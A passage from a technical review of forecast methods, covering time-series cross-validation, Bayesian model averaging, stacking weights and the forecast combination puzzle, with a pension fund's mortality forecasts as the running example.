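Hiding several consecutive years also lets the forecaster score them jointly or pointwise (one year at a time). Cooper and colleagues found that this choice mattered more than the choice of cross-validation scheme, and in their simulation pointwise scoring got worse as dependence grew. Each simulated value depended on the previous two, with coefficients of $0.75\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$, and on two outside variables with effects of 0.5 and 1. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 took the series from no dependence over time to a very persistent one. Both candidate models used only one lag and left out the stronger outside variable. Only the better one included the weaker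 variable.

With no dependence, joint and pointwise scoring did about equally well. Stronger dependence made the pointwise score differences much more variable and shifted them in favour of the worse model. In a simplified version with 100 observations, where the error rates can be calculated directly, pointwise methods chose the worse model almost every time at $\alpha = 1$. With the weaker variable's effect four times as large, both kinds of scoring chose correctly except under the strongest dependence.

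Cooper and colleagues also computed the scores the models would actually get on new data from the same process, and the pointwise version of these scores favoured the worse model too. Leakage therefore doesn't explain this failure. A bigger sample of pointwise scores would only have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely.

The schemes' settings had a U-shaped effect on the error rate, because too small a block fails to capture how successive values move together, and too large a block or gap leaves less data for training. Making $v$ large enough was by far the most important choice. Leave-future-out picked the worse model substantially more often than the schemes that used later data, which Cooper and colleagues attribute to its smaller training sets. It also needed longer series to bring the error rate below 1%.

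They advise practitioners to first check each model on its own and improve it until it describes the data adequately. They recommend joint scoring only when dependence is strong or the pointwise results are unclear. Joint scoring takes more computing time because the importance-sampling shortcut that makes leave-one-out fast tends to fail when the forecaster removes several observations at once. They also accept leave-future-out when it clearly separates the models despite the lost data.

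This is the best evidence against always respecting time order, but the test conditions favoured ordinary cross-validation. The simulated processes were stationary, so later data were as relevant as earlier data and using them had little downside.

### Series whose process changes

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated autoregressive series of 10,000 values whose mean, coefficients or noise level could change over time. Each validation scheme used the first 80% of a series to estimate a model's error, and he compared this estimate with the model's actual error on the last 20%. The table gives the average squared difference between the two, multiplied by 100, for a linear model over 1,000 series of each type. Lower values are better.

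| Process | Random ten-fold | Blocked ten-fold | Expanding window | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| Jumps in the mean | 2.60 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Coefficients drift at random | 2.61 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.487 |

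Cross-validation was slightly better on the stationary series and clearly worse when the coefficients drifted. Blocking removed most of the error caused by a jumping mean but little of the error caused by drifting coefficients. Cross-validation did better when the changes were cyclical, presumably because the later data contained conditions that recurred. Schnaubelt also compared the methods on daily prices of S&P 500 shares, where random cross-validation again gave the worst estimates.

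How much the process changes also matters. When the coefficients shrank by less than about 6% over the series, all the schemes did about equally well except validation on the last block alone. Between 6% and 18%, schemes that respect time order were better, and beyond 18% the last block alone gave the best estimate. But with the shrinkage fixed at 10%, cross-validation, particularly blocked cross-validation, again gave better estimates on series shorter than about 2,000 values. Schnaubelt explains that the error from having too little training data falls as the series gets longer, while the error from a changing process stays about the same. A forty-year mortality series has far fewer than 2,000 values, which favours cross-validation if the change is mild. However, his shortest series had 250 values, and a real structural break can be much larger than a 10% change.

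Most of these results concern how accurately a validation scheme estimates a model's error, but a scheme that estimates error poorly can still rank models well.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, treated estimating a model's error and choosing between models as separate tests. In an earlier comparison on 174 real series, blocked cross-validation estimated error best when the series was stationary. When it wasn't, the best scheme picked ten origins at random, fitted the model to the stretch before each one and scored it on the stretch after. Random cross-validation gave the worst estimates overall. In the newer study, ten schemes each chose among 50 autoregressive models using the first 70% of each of 3,111 series. The study then measured how much worse the chosen model forecast the remaining 30% than the best of the 50 did.

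Every scheme was bad at finding the single best model, succeeding 7% to 10% of the time against 2% for a random pick, but missing it usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The typical loss in accuracy was 0.28% for an expanding window, 0.29% for blocked cross-validation and 0.32% for random cross-validation. Only a single split at the end of the series was clearly worse, at 0.58%. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values the losses were larger, and random cross-validation (1.30%) did slightly better than an expanding window (1.39%) and clearly better than a rolling one (1.70%). Random cross-validation was therefore competitive for choosing models, even though it gave the worst error estimates.

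These differences are small compared with the spread between series, so they don't establish that cross-validation is better. They suggest that breaking time order does little harm in this setting, which is close to the one Bergmeir and colleagues describe, with models that use only lagged values and forecast one step ahead. Nearly all the series were daily, and even the short ones were more than ten times as long as the pension fund's.

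### Rankings, weights and a test

The disagreement is partly about what the forecaster wants to predict. In the Stan forum thread *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models*, Aki Vehtari says leave-one-out is valid for a time series. However, it suits predicting a missing measurement at a time the data already cover, while leave-future-out suits predicting later values. His rule of thumb there is leave-one-out for the scatter and leave-future-out for the movement. His 2018 post applies the same conditions to AIC and WAIC, two formulas that estimate predictive accuracy from a single fit, so replacing cross-validation with one of them doesn't avoid the problem.

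For a forecaster with several models, the main question is whether leakage changes the models' ranking and weights or only their absolute scores. Vehtari guesses that the ranking usually stays the same but the differences between models shrink. The results of Cerqueira and colleagues are consistent with his guess about the ranking.

Smaller score differences can change a combined forecast even when the ranking of the models stays the same. Pseudo-BMA weights each model in proportion to the exponential of its validation log score. If the drift model leads the no-change model by 2 under leave-future-out, its weight is 0.88. If leakage halves the lead, the weight falls to 0.73. Leave-one-out also sums scores over more years, which increases the total lead, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the drift model's weight. Cerqueira, Cooper and their colleagues studied the choice of a single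 model, and Schnaubelt studied the accuracy of error estimates, so none of them measured the effect on weights.

To settle the question for short series, an experiment would need many series of about forty values, some simulated with a constant drift, some simulated with a break in the drift, and some real. The candidate models should differ in how they continue a trend, because leakage ought to matter most there. For each series, the researcher would compute weights by leave-one-out, blocked cross-validation and leave-future-out, then compare the log scores of the combined forecasts on a later test period, at horizons of one and ten years.

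The design also needs a control for training size, because leave-one-out fits its models to more data than leave-future-out does. The control can be a version of leave-one-out that fits each model to a random sample of rows, with as many rows as leave-future-out would have had. If this version had the same test scores as leave-future-out, time order would not matter for the weights, and the extra data would be an advantage with no drawback. If it did worse only on the series with a break, the choice between the two methods would depend on how likely the forecaster thinks a break is. If it also did clearly worse on the constant-drift series, that would be strong evidence against using ordinary cross-validation for trend models at all.

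## Learning weights from validation scores

A combined forecast should give more weight to models that forecast well. Leave-one-out scores can fail to show how differently two models, such as the drift and no-change models, continue a trend. This is the main reason to learn the weights from scores on later data.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, computed model weights from leave-one-out scores. In a reply to critics, they say that a forecaster who mainly wants to predict the next value can instead use densities that leave out all later data, or several-step-ahead densities if a longer horizon matters. The rest of the method stays the same, because it needs only the density that each model gave to each validation point. They caution that average past performance matches performance at the next point only if the process is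 stationary.

### Three ways to turn scores into weights

The posterior probability that BMA uses as a model's weight is

$$w_k = \frac{a_k Z_k}{\sum_j a_j Z_j}$$

Here $a_k$ is the probability the forecaster gave model $k$, or $M_k$, before seeing the data, often the same for every model. $Z_k$ is the marginal likelihood, which is the density model $k$ assigns to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters.

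Pseudo-BMA replaces the marginal likelihood with the exponential of the validation log score. If model $k$ gave density $p_{k,i}$ to validation point $i$, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}, \qquad S_k = \sum_i \log p_{k,i}$$

The stacking weights are the solution to

$$\max_w \sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,i} \qquad \text{with } w_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Pseudo-BMA scores each model separately and then compares the totals, whereas stacking scores the mixture. Suppose two models gave these densities to four validation points:

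| Validation point | Model A | Model B | Stacked mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1375 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Total log score | −5.74 | −6.03 | −5.31 |

Model A's density is twice model B's on three points and one-sixth of B's on the fourth. Multiplying the densities gives 0.0032 for A and 0.0024 for B, a ratio of 4 to 3, so pseudo-BMA gives A a weight of 4/7, or 0.57.

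For stacking, let $w$ be A's weight. The pooled density is $0.2 + 0.2w$ at three points and $0.3 - 0.25w$ at the third. The score is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{3}{1+w} = \frac{1}{1.2 - w}$$

This gives $w = 0.65$. The mixture does worse than A on the three ordinary points, but its density at the third point is almost three times A's, and that gain outweighs the losses. With the pseudo-BMA weight the mixture would score −5.32, so the choice of method hardly matters on these four points. The stacked score is also optimistic, because the weight was fitted to the same four points.

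### What happens as the data accumulate

If the same pattern repeats ten times, for forty points in all, A's lead in log score grows from 0.29 to 2.88, and the ratio of the products grows from 4/3 to $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 17.8. Pseudo-BMA raises A's weight to 0.95. Stacking keeps its weight for A at 0.65, because the total score is ten times larger at every value of $w$, so it peaks at the same $w$. The pseudo-BMA pool now scores −55.9, which is worse per point than its score on the original four points, and the stacked mixture scores −53.1.

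The ratio of two pseudo-BMA weights is the exponential of a sum of score differences. If one model is better on average, however slightly, the sum grows with the number of points and the other model's weight shrinks towards zero. The BMA ratio behaves the same way. Both kinds of weight measure the evidence about which single model is best, and that evidence can become overwhelming even when a mixture of the models would forecast better than either one.

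*Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009; later published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 2011) gives a simple test for whether a second model belongs in a pool with a first. It does if the ratio of its density to the first model's, averaged over the points, is above 1. A model with a lower total score can therefore get a positive weight if it does much better at the few points where the other model does badly. In the example, the ratios of B's density to A's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6, which average 1.875, so B gets a positive weight despite its lower total score.

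Yao and colleagues also propose pseudo-BMA+, a less drastic version of pseudo-BMA that accounts for the limited number of validation points. It repeatedly draws random weights for the points, recomputes the pseudo-BMA weights, and averages the results. On the forty points, this lowers A's weight from 0.95 to about 0.67. A's weight still approaches 1 as points are added, because A's lead grows in proportion to the number of points while the uncertainty about it grows with the square root. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, with pseudo-BMA+ as an alternative that needs less computation.

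### Whether the true model is on the list

BMA has a strong justification when one of the candidate models generated the data, which statisticians call the M-closed case. If the forecaster's prior probabilities are right, BMA follows the rules of probability, and no other forecast has a better expected log score when averaged over the processes that the prior allows. BMA is then right to end up with a single model, because that model is the true one. Geweke and Amisano prove that, given enough data, the best pool in stacking also gives the true model all the weight.

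The M-open case, in which none of the candidates is true, is more common. Geweke and Amisano see no reason, at least in the social sciences, to believe that any model under consideration is true. BMA then converges to the model whose average log score is closest to that of the true process.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates have the same standard deviation and means of 1 through 8. The expected log score per observation is 0.08 below that of the true distribution for the candidate at 3, and 0.18 below for the candidate at 4. After 100 observations, the candidate at 3 is expected to be ahead by 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, and BMA forecasts a mean of 3.0 however much data arrives. A mixture with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on those two candidates has the right mean, though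 its variance is 1.24 instead of 1. Over 500 simulations, stacking had a better log score than BMA except in extremely small samples.

They then added copies of the candidate at 4 to the list, keeping the sample at 15 observations. Each copy had its own prior probability, so BMA's total weight on 4 grew with each copy and its forecasts got worse. Stacking was essentially unaffected, because copies don't make any new mixture possible. A forecaster with several close variants of one mortality model faces the same problem with BMA, unless the prior probabilities allow for the overlap.

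In a second experiment, the true process was a regression on fifteen variables. When each candidate used only one of the variables, stacking beat all the other methods at sample sizes from 5 to 200. When the candidates used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all fifteen, they included the true model. With large samples, almost every method then put all its weight on the true model. BMA did not, even though having the true model among the candidates should have been its best case. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. BMA is optimal on average over coefficients drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for one particular set of coefficients.

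In these experiments, stacking was unstable in extremely small samples, and the leave-one-out scores it uses were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter.

Stacking also doesn't always predict better than BMA. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), the candidate models came from a language prompt. Stacking spread weight over several models but matched BMA's log score on held-out data. The paper concludes that the two methods differ in how they represent uncertainty about the models but have about the same predictive accuracy. Its version of stacking pulled the weights towards the BMA weights, which may have made the scores more similar.

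No choice of weights can make up for a bad list of models. Merlise Clyde, commenting on the 2018 paper, moved the true mean in the first example from 3.4 to 42 and kept the eight candidates. BMA then selects the candidate with mean 8, and stacking does no better. The pension fund would have the same problem if the death rate fell faster than all its models predicted. Another commenter, Bertrand Clarke, objected that Yao and colleagues used the log score both to build the stacked forecast and to judge it, and asked whether that score was the right measure of performance.

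### The part of the BMA score that comes from the prior

BMA seems to use no validation at all, but its marginal likelihood is a sum of forecast scores. By the rules of probability, the density of a whole series is the density of the first value, times the density of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y_{1:N} \mid M_k) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \log p(y_{i+1} \mid y_{1:i}, M_k)$$

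This is the one-step leave-future-out score with no minimum training period ($L = 0$). The first term scores a forecast made from the prior alone, and the next few score forecasts from models fitted to very few observations.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, note that a tenth of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They argue that it may be unfair to penalize a model because the analyst chose its prior poorly. Vague priors, which analysts often choose to avoid influencing the result, are penalized most because they spread their density over values that never occur.

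The death-rate example shows how much this can matter. Take the 1979 rate as given and use the data up to 2008, when the rate was 10.6. Assume that both models have yearly noise of 0.16 and start with equal probability. The drift model also needs a prior for its drift, here a bell curve centred on zero. The last column drops the first nineteen terms of the sum, so only the forecasts for 1999–2008 count:

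| Standard deviation of the prior on the drift | Drift model's forecast from 2008 for 2018 | BMA weight on the drift model | Pseudo-BMA weight on the drift model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 9.81 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 9.81 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Widening the prior from 1 to 10 leaves the drift model's forecast unchanged to two decimals, because twenty-nine yearly changes outweigh either prior, but its BMA weight falls from 0.51 to 0.09. Nearly all of the drop comes from the first term, because the wider prior gives the first yearly change about a tenth of the density that the narrower one does. Yao and colleagues describe the same effect for a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Increasing the prior's scale from 10 to 100 has practically no effect on the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten.

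The pseudo-BMA weights barely change because the data up to 1998 already determine the drift. They are just under one half because the death rate fell more slowly after 1998 than before, which slightly favours the no-change model. With one-step leave-future-out scores, pseudo-BMA is the same calculation as BMA in which the first $L$ years are used to fit the models but not scored. Fong and Holmes propose a similar remedy, in which scoring begins after the model has been fitted to, for example, 10% or 50% of the data. Delaying the scoring removes most of the sensitivity to the prior, but the weight still tends to end up on one model.

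They also give an argument for the full marginal likelihood. It is the only score of its kind that stays the same when the analyst reorders the data, which is a natural requirement when the order carries no information. The argument is much weaker for time series, where the order does carry information.

### Prediction pools for share returns

Geweke and Amisano tested pooling six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. They fitted each model to a rolling window of 1,250 trading days, about five years, and scored its 7,324 one-day forecasts from December 1976 to December 2005. The best single model was t-GARCH, in which volatility depends on recent returns and extreme days are fairly common. A model that switches between hidden market states came second, 19 points of log score behind t-GARCH. EGARCH, a related model that makes no extra allowance for extreme days, was 232 points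 behind. A 19-point lead means odds of more than 100 million to one, so BMA would use t-GARCH almost exclusively.

The best pool of two models combined EGARCH with the hidden-state model and beat t-GARCH alone by 37 points. With all six models available, the best pool gave positive weights only to t-GARCH, EGARCH and the hidden-state model.

Geweke and Amisano also show that weights are a poor guide to how useful each model is. The hidden-state model had the smallest of the three weights, but removing it lowered the mixture's score the most, by 31 points. Removing t-GARCH, which had the largest weight, lowered the score by only 16, because the other models could largely replace it. The model with the best score can even get zero weight. Suppose model 1 gives a density of 0.4 to each of two outcomes, model 2 gives 0.1 and 1.0, and model 3 gives 1.0 and 0.1. Model 1 has the best score, but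 an equal mixture of models 2 and 3 has a density of 0.55 at both outcomes, and giving model 1 any weight would lower it.

The pools above used weights fitted to all 7,324 days, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Geweke and Amisano therefore also recomputed the weights every day from earlier forecasts only, which is stacking on leave-future-out scores. These weights varied a great deal, but the pool's total log score of −9,267.8 was only 3 points below that of the pool fitted with hindsight and nearly 50 points above that of t-GARCH alone. Over 7,324 days, a 50-point gain means the pool gave each day's outcome less than 1% more density on average.

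Changing the weights hardly changed the score, because the stacking objective was nearly flat around its maximum. An equal mixture of the three useful models scored −9,265.6, slightly better than the weights learned day by day. But choosing those three models took hindsight. The experiment also had thousands of validation points, whereas the pension fund has ten.

### Weights that vary with conditions

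Ordinary stacking gives each model one weight for all circumstances. If the third point in the four-point example were an epidemic year, and model B handled such years better, it would make sense to rely on A in ordinary years and on B in epidemic years. This would raise the pool's log score on the four points from −5.31 to −3.95, but the weight for epidemic years would be based on a single observation.

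*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise between one set of weights for all conditions and separate weights for each. Each weight is a function of the conditions $x$, so the pooled density at point $i$ is $\sum_k w_k(x_i)\,p_{k,i}$. A prior pulls the weights for different conditions towards a common average, most strongly for conditions with few observations, and the data help determine how strong the pull is. Without this pull, freely varying weights would overfit by choosing whichever model happened to do best at each point. Even with the prior, Yao and colleagues advise against letting the weights depend on many variables.

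The forecaster has to know the conditions in advance to use such weights. That is easy for age, sex or horizon, but in 2018 nobody could have said which of the next ten years would have an epidemic.

For time series, Yao and colleagues use one-step-ahead densities and let recent dates count for more. One of their suggestions is to multiply the log score at time $t$, in a series of length $T$, by

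$$\pi_t = 1 + \gamma - (1 - t/T)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the forecaster chooses. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the multiplier rises from about 0.1 at the start of the series to 1.1 at the end. Weights can also change over time themselves. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) recomputes them at every time step from the one-step-ahead densities. The reply to critics in the 2018 paper suggests a penalty on changes from one date to the next, which would stop the weights from following noise.

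### Uncertainty about the weights

Hierarchical stacking treats the stacking objective as a log-likelihood, so it produces a posterior distribution for the weights as well as a best value. In the four-point example, if every weight between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for A's weight has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The standard deviation was 0.29 before any data, so four points give almost no information about the weight, even though stacking gives a best value of 0.65. With forty points, the mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.15.

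*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its predictions. It combines three models of stars' masses and radii, using weights that vary smoothly with the star's properties.

For a single forecast, however, only the posterior mean of the weights matters. The pooled density is linear in the weights, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same result as using the mean. Uncertainty still affects the forecast because, with few validation points, the mean stays close to its starting value, which here is an equal split between the two models.

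## Giving every model the same weight

When there are few validation points, a careful method for learning weights produces nearly equal weights anyway. A forecaster could instead give every model the same weight and use the validation years for fitting. These simple averages have done well in forecasting contests. Wang and colleagues report that the simple average beat the individual methods on 1,001 series in the first M-competition. In M4, a later contest with 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

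The economists James Stock and Mark Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004. The best often made little or no use of the data, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces to their paper. It is a puzzle because any method that learns weights could choose equal ones, so with enough data it should do at least as well as equal weighting.

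### The best weight for two forecasts

Bates and Granger worked out the best weight for two forecasts in 1969. Suppose the forecast errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ average zero, have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and have correlation $\rho$. With weight $w$ on the first forecast, the combined error is $we_1 + (1-w)e_2$, and its variance is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

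This is a U-shaped curve in $w$. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{D}, \qquad D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Here $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Any other weight costs $D(w-w^*)^2$ in extra variance.

If two models' forecast errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the errors has variance $D = 0.45$, and the best weight on the better model is $w^* = 0.33/0.45 = 0.73$. The error variance is 0.968 with the best weight, 0.9925 with equal weights and 1 with the better model alone. Knowing the best weight exactly therefore reduces the error variance by about 2.5% compared with equal weights.

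Unequal weights gain even less in Bates and Granger's own example. They combined two forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles in 1953, with mean squared errors of 196 and 188. The equal-weight average had a mean squared error of 150. Applying the formula to the twelve pairs of errors gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53, which lower that error by only 0.1, even though they were chosen with hindsight.

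### What it costs to estimate the weight

The forecaster doesn't know $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ or $\rho$ and has to estimate the weight from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, treat the estimated weight $\hat w$ as a random quantity. If it is independent of the forecasts it combines and correct on average, the error variance becomes

$$V(w^*) + \mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,D$$

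The combined error equals $e_2 - w(e_2 - e_1)$, so the weight that minimizes past squared errors is the slope from regressing $e_2$ on $e_2 - e_1$. With $n$ independent past forecasts, the variance of the estimated slope is about $V(w^*)/(nD)$. Multiplying by $D$ gives the second term, an added squared error of about $V(w^*)/n$, which is $0.968/n$ in the example.

With ten past forecasts, the learned combination has an error variance of about 1.065, worse than both the simple average and the better model alone. With a hundred, the variance is 0.978. Learning the weights breaks even at about 40 past forecasts, where the variance added by estimating them equals the possible gain, $0.968/n = 0.0245$. This approximation slightly understates the added variance on short records, because with normally distributed errors the exact value is $0.968/(n-2)$.

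Another way to put the break-even is that learning pays once the standard error of the weight is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half. That distance grows quickly as the models' accuracy diverges. Keeping the correlation at 0.8 and changing only the second model gives:

| Error standard deviation of the second model | Best weight on the first | Error variance, best weight | Error variance, equal weights | Past forecasts needed to break even |
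|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.939 | 0.946 | 151 |
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.968 | 0.9925 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 1.090 | 11 |

In the last row the learned weight nearly discards the weaker model, and the result is hardly better than using the first model alone.

Estimating weights adds more error as the number of models grows. Combining $m$ models means estimating $m-1$ weights, and each adds roughly $V(w^*)/n$ to the error variance, where $n$ is the number of independent forecasts. With five models and ten independent forecasts, estimating the weights adds at least 40% to the error variance.

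The calculation assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, that the past errors are independent of each other, and that the variances and correlation stay the same. The pension fund's ten-year forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. The calculation also assumes that the weight is independent of the forecasts, which is often false because the forecaster estimates both from the same data. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even when every forecast is unbiased. A simple average can't become biased this way.

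### Explanations of the puzzle

Smith and Wallis (2009) make essentially the break-even argument in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a limited sample, and support this with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. They concluded that the simple average's advantage in that study was too small to matter in practice.

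Estimation error can outweigh the gain from using optimal weights only if that gain is small. Elliott (2011) derived bounds on the gain in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, and Wang and colleagues summarize his result as gains that are often too small to make up for the estimation error. The gain is zero when all the models have the same error variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. Conditions close to these are common because forecasters tend to fit similar models to the same data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* describes a related suggestion by Huang and Lee that the best weights are close to equal when all the candidate forecasts have little predictive power.

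The same paper lists structural breaks as a separate cause. Hendry and Clements showed in 2004 that when every model is wrong in some way and breaks occur in the variables the models use, methods that try to find the best weights may do worse than the simple average. More data may not fix this, because it can come from before the break.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the emphasis on weights, arguing that estimating them adds no variability, to a first approximation, to the usual test of which combination forecasts better. A possible reason is that the U-shaped curve is flat near its lowest point, so a small error in the weight has a much smaller effect on accuracy. Errors in fitting the models are not reduced in this way, and according to the paper, the variability they cause can easily overwhelm the effect of large differences in the weights.

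The two accounts are compatible. Estimating the weight does add error, but that error shrinks like $1/n$, while the noise in any comparison of accuracy shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the example, the best weight lowers the mean squared error by 0.0245 compared with equal weights, but with normally distributed errors the difference in squared error on a single forecast has a standard deviation of 0.31. A researcher would need about 640 independent test forecasts for the gap to reach two standard errors. Many published comparisons use far fewer, so the method that wins, whether a simple average or a learned combination, may be no better than the other.

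### Ignoring the correlations

Bates and Granger also proposed a compromise between equal weights and the full formula, which weights each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error and ignores the correlation. In the example, this gives the first model a weight of $1.21/2.21 = 0.55$. The error variance is 0.984, about a third of the way from its value under equal weights to its value under the best weight.

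This weight is much easier to estimate. With normally distributed errors, the loss from estimating it is about $0.04/n$, roughly a twentieth of the loss for the full formula. It beats equal weights after about five past forecasts, and the full formula beats it only after about sixty. Smith and Wallis also found support for ignoring the correlations, and Wang and colleagues report that large early comparisons reached the same conclusion.

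The full formula has another drawback when the models are similar. It gives the weaker model a negative weight whenever the correlation is above the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, as Claeskens and colleagues show. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.24 and −0.24. The combination then relies on the weaker model's error being a larger version of the better one's, and its forecasts can be badly wrong if the correlation changes.

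### Learning one set of weights from many series

All of this concerns a single series. A retailer with thousands of products can learn one set of weights for all of them, which provides many more past forecasts to learn from without adding any weights to estimate. In M4, the three best methods all used information from the whole collection of series. The runner-up trained a model that predicted the weights for nine standard forecasting models from 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend.

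Bosch and colleagues give the strongest evidence for learning how to combine models. They compared 33 ways of combining the same eleven models on 50 real datasets containing about 90,000 series. They tested on each dataset's last forecast horizon and took validation forecasts from the five windows before it. The table shows the average error relative to the median of the eleven forecasts, which stands in for the simple averages. Lower is better.

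| Combination method | Probabilistic forecasts | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the models | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single model with the best validation score | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights based on each model's validation error | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Learned linear weights | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Learned nonlinear combination | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 |

Multi-layer stacking, the paper's own proposal, combines the forecasts of fourteen combination methods. It trains these methods on the first four validation windows, uses the fifth to set each method's weight, and then retrains the methods on all five. It had the lowest error of the eight kinds of method on 20 of the 50 datasets for probabilistic forecasts and on 17 for point forecasts. The median had the lowest error on 3 and 7 datasets, respectively.

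Bosch and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the puzzle, and point out that the older studies used small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. The break-even calculation would predict much the same reversal. For point forecasts, the best linear method used one weight per model, shared by every series in a dataset. Their dataset of 107 monthly American economic series has a 12-month horizon, so five windows give 6,420 validation points for estimating ten free weights. The points are far from independent, but even a small fraction of that number of independent points would be plenty.

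The margins are modest, at 5% for probabilistic forecasts and 2.5% for point forecasts with linear weights. They may also slightly overstate the advantage of linear weights, because Bosch and colleagues tried eighteen linear methods and only two simple averages, and the table shows whichever of each kind did best on the test data. The flexible nonlinear methods did worse than the median, so having a lot of data doesn't make every way of learning weights work well.

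The linear weights' gain also depended on which models were combined. When Bosch and colleagues removed the five strongest models and kept six, that gain fell from 5.3% to 2.2% on probabilistic forecasts, while multi-layer stacking still gained 5.3%. Multi-layer stacking tended to do poorly on the eleven datasets where the combination methods differed most in accuracy. The researchers suspect that it needed more validation data there.

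None of the 50 datasets is annual. The closest one to the pension fund's problem is a large set of quarterly series from M4. An equal-weight combination came third in M4, which is more relevant to yearly data and suggests that learning has less of an advantage there.

### Correcting an equal-weight forecast

A forecaster can also keep the equal weights and use past errors in another way. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, noticed that the errors of Bates and Granger's combined airline forecast are strongly related from month to month, with a correlation of about 0.54. If the combination was too low last month, it will probably be too low again. They therefore add half of the latest error to the next forecast:

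$$\tilde y^{\,\mathrm{corrected}}_{t+1} = \tilde y_{t+1} + 0.5\,(y_t - \tilde y_t)$$

The combined forecast was 1 too high in January 1953 and 2 too high in February. The correction lowers the February forecast by 0.5, so its error falls to 1.5. Over the year, the correction reduces the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than combining the forecasts gave.

Liu and Vasnev then combined unemployment forecasts from six regular participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. Weights learned from past errors gave a mean squared error of 0.161, slightly worse than the simple average's 0.156, as expected from the puzzle. Correcting each combination by half its previous error lowered the mean squared error to 0.092 for the learned weights and 0.080 for the simple average. They recommend the corrected simple average for now.

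How well this works depends on how soon the forecaster learns the latest error. Survey participants reply in the middle of a quarter, before the official figure for that quarter exists. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) of the corrected average, one quarter ahead, relative to that of the uncorrected average. The data run from 1969 to mid-2025, excluding 2020–2022, except that the consumer price data start in 1981.

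| Series | Using the latest error, as if already known | Using the survey's estimate for the current quarter | Using the last error actually published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

When the correction uses only information a forecaster would have had at the time, most of the gain disappears, and adding half the error often makes the forecast worse. The gain is also smaller at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, even the best correction factor for each series lowers the error by only 1% to 3%. The pension fund would learn the error of a ten-year forecast a decade after making it, so the method offers it very little.

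Liu and Vasnev also simulated breaks. Two forecasts had errors that persisted from one period to the next, and halfway through 120 periods the persistence changed. The figures below are mean squared errors after the break, relative to the uncorrected simple average:

| Change in persistence (first forecast, second forecast) | Adding half the latest error | Adding a fraction estimated from all past errors |
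|---|---|---|
| Falls from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.1) | 1.11 | 1.21 |
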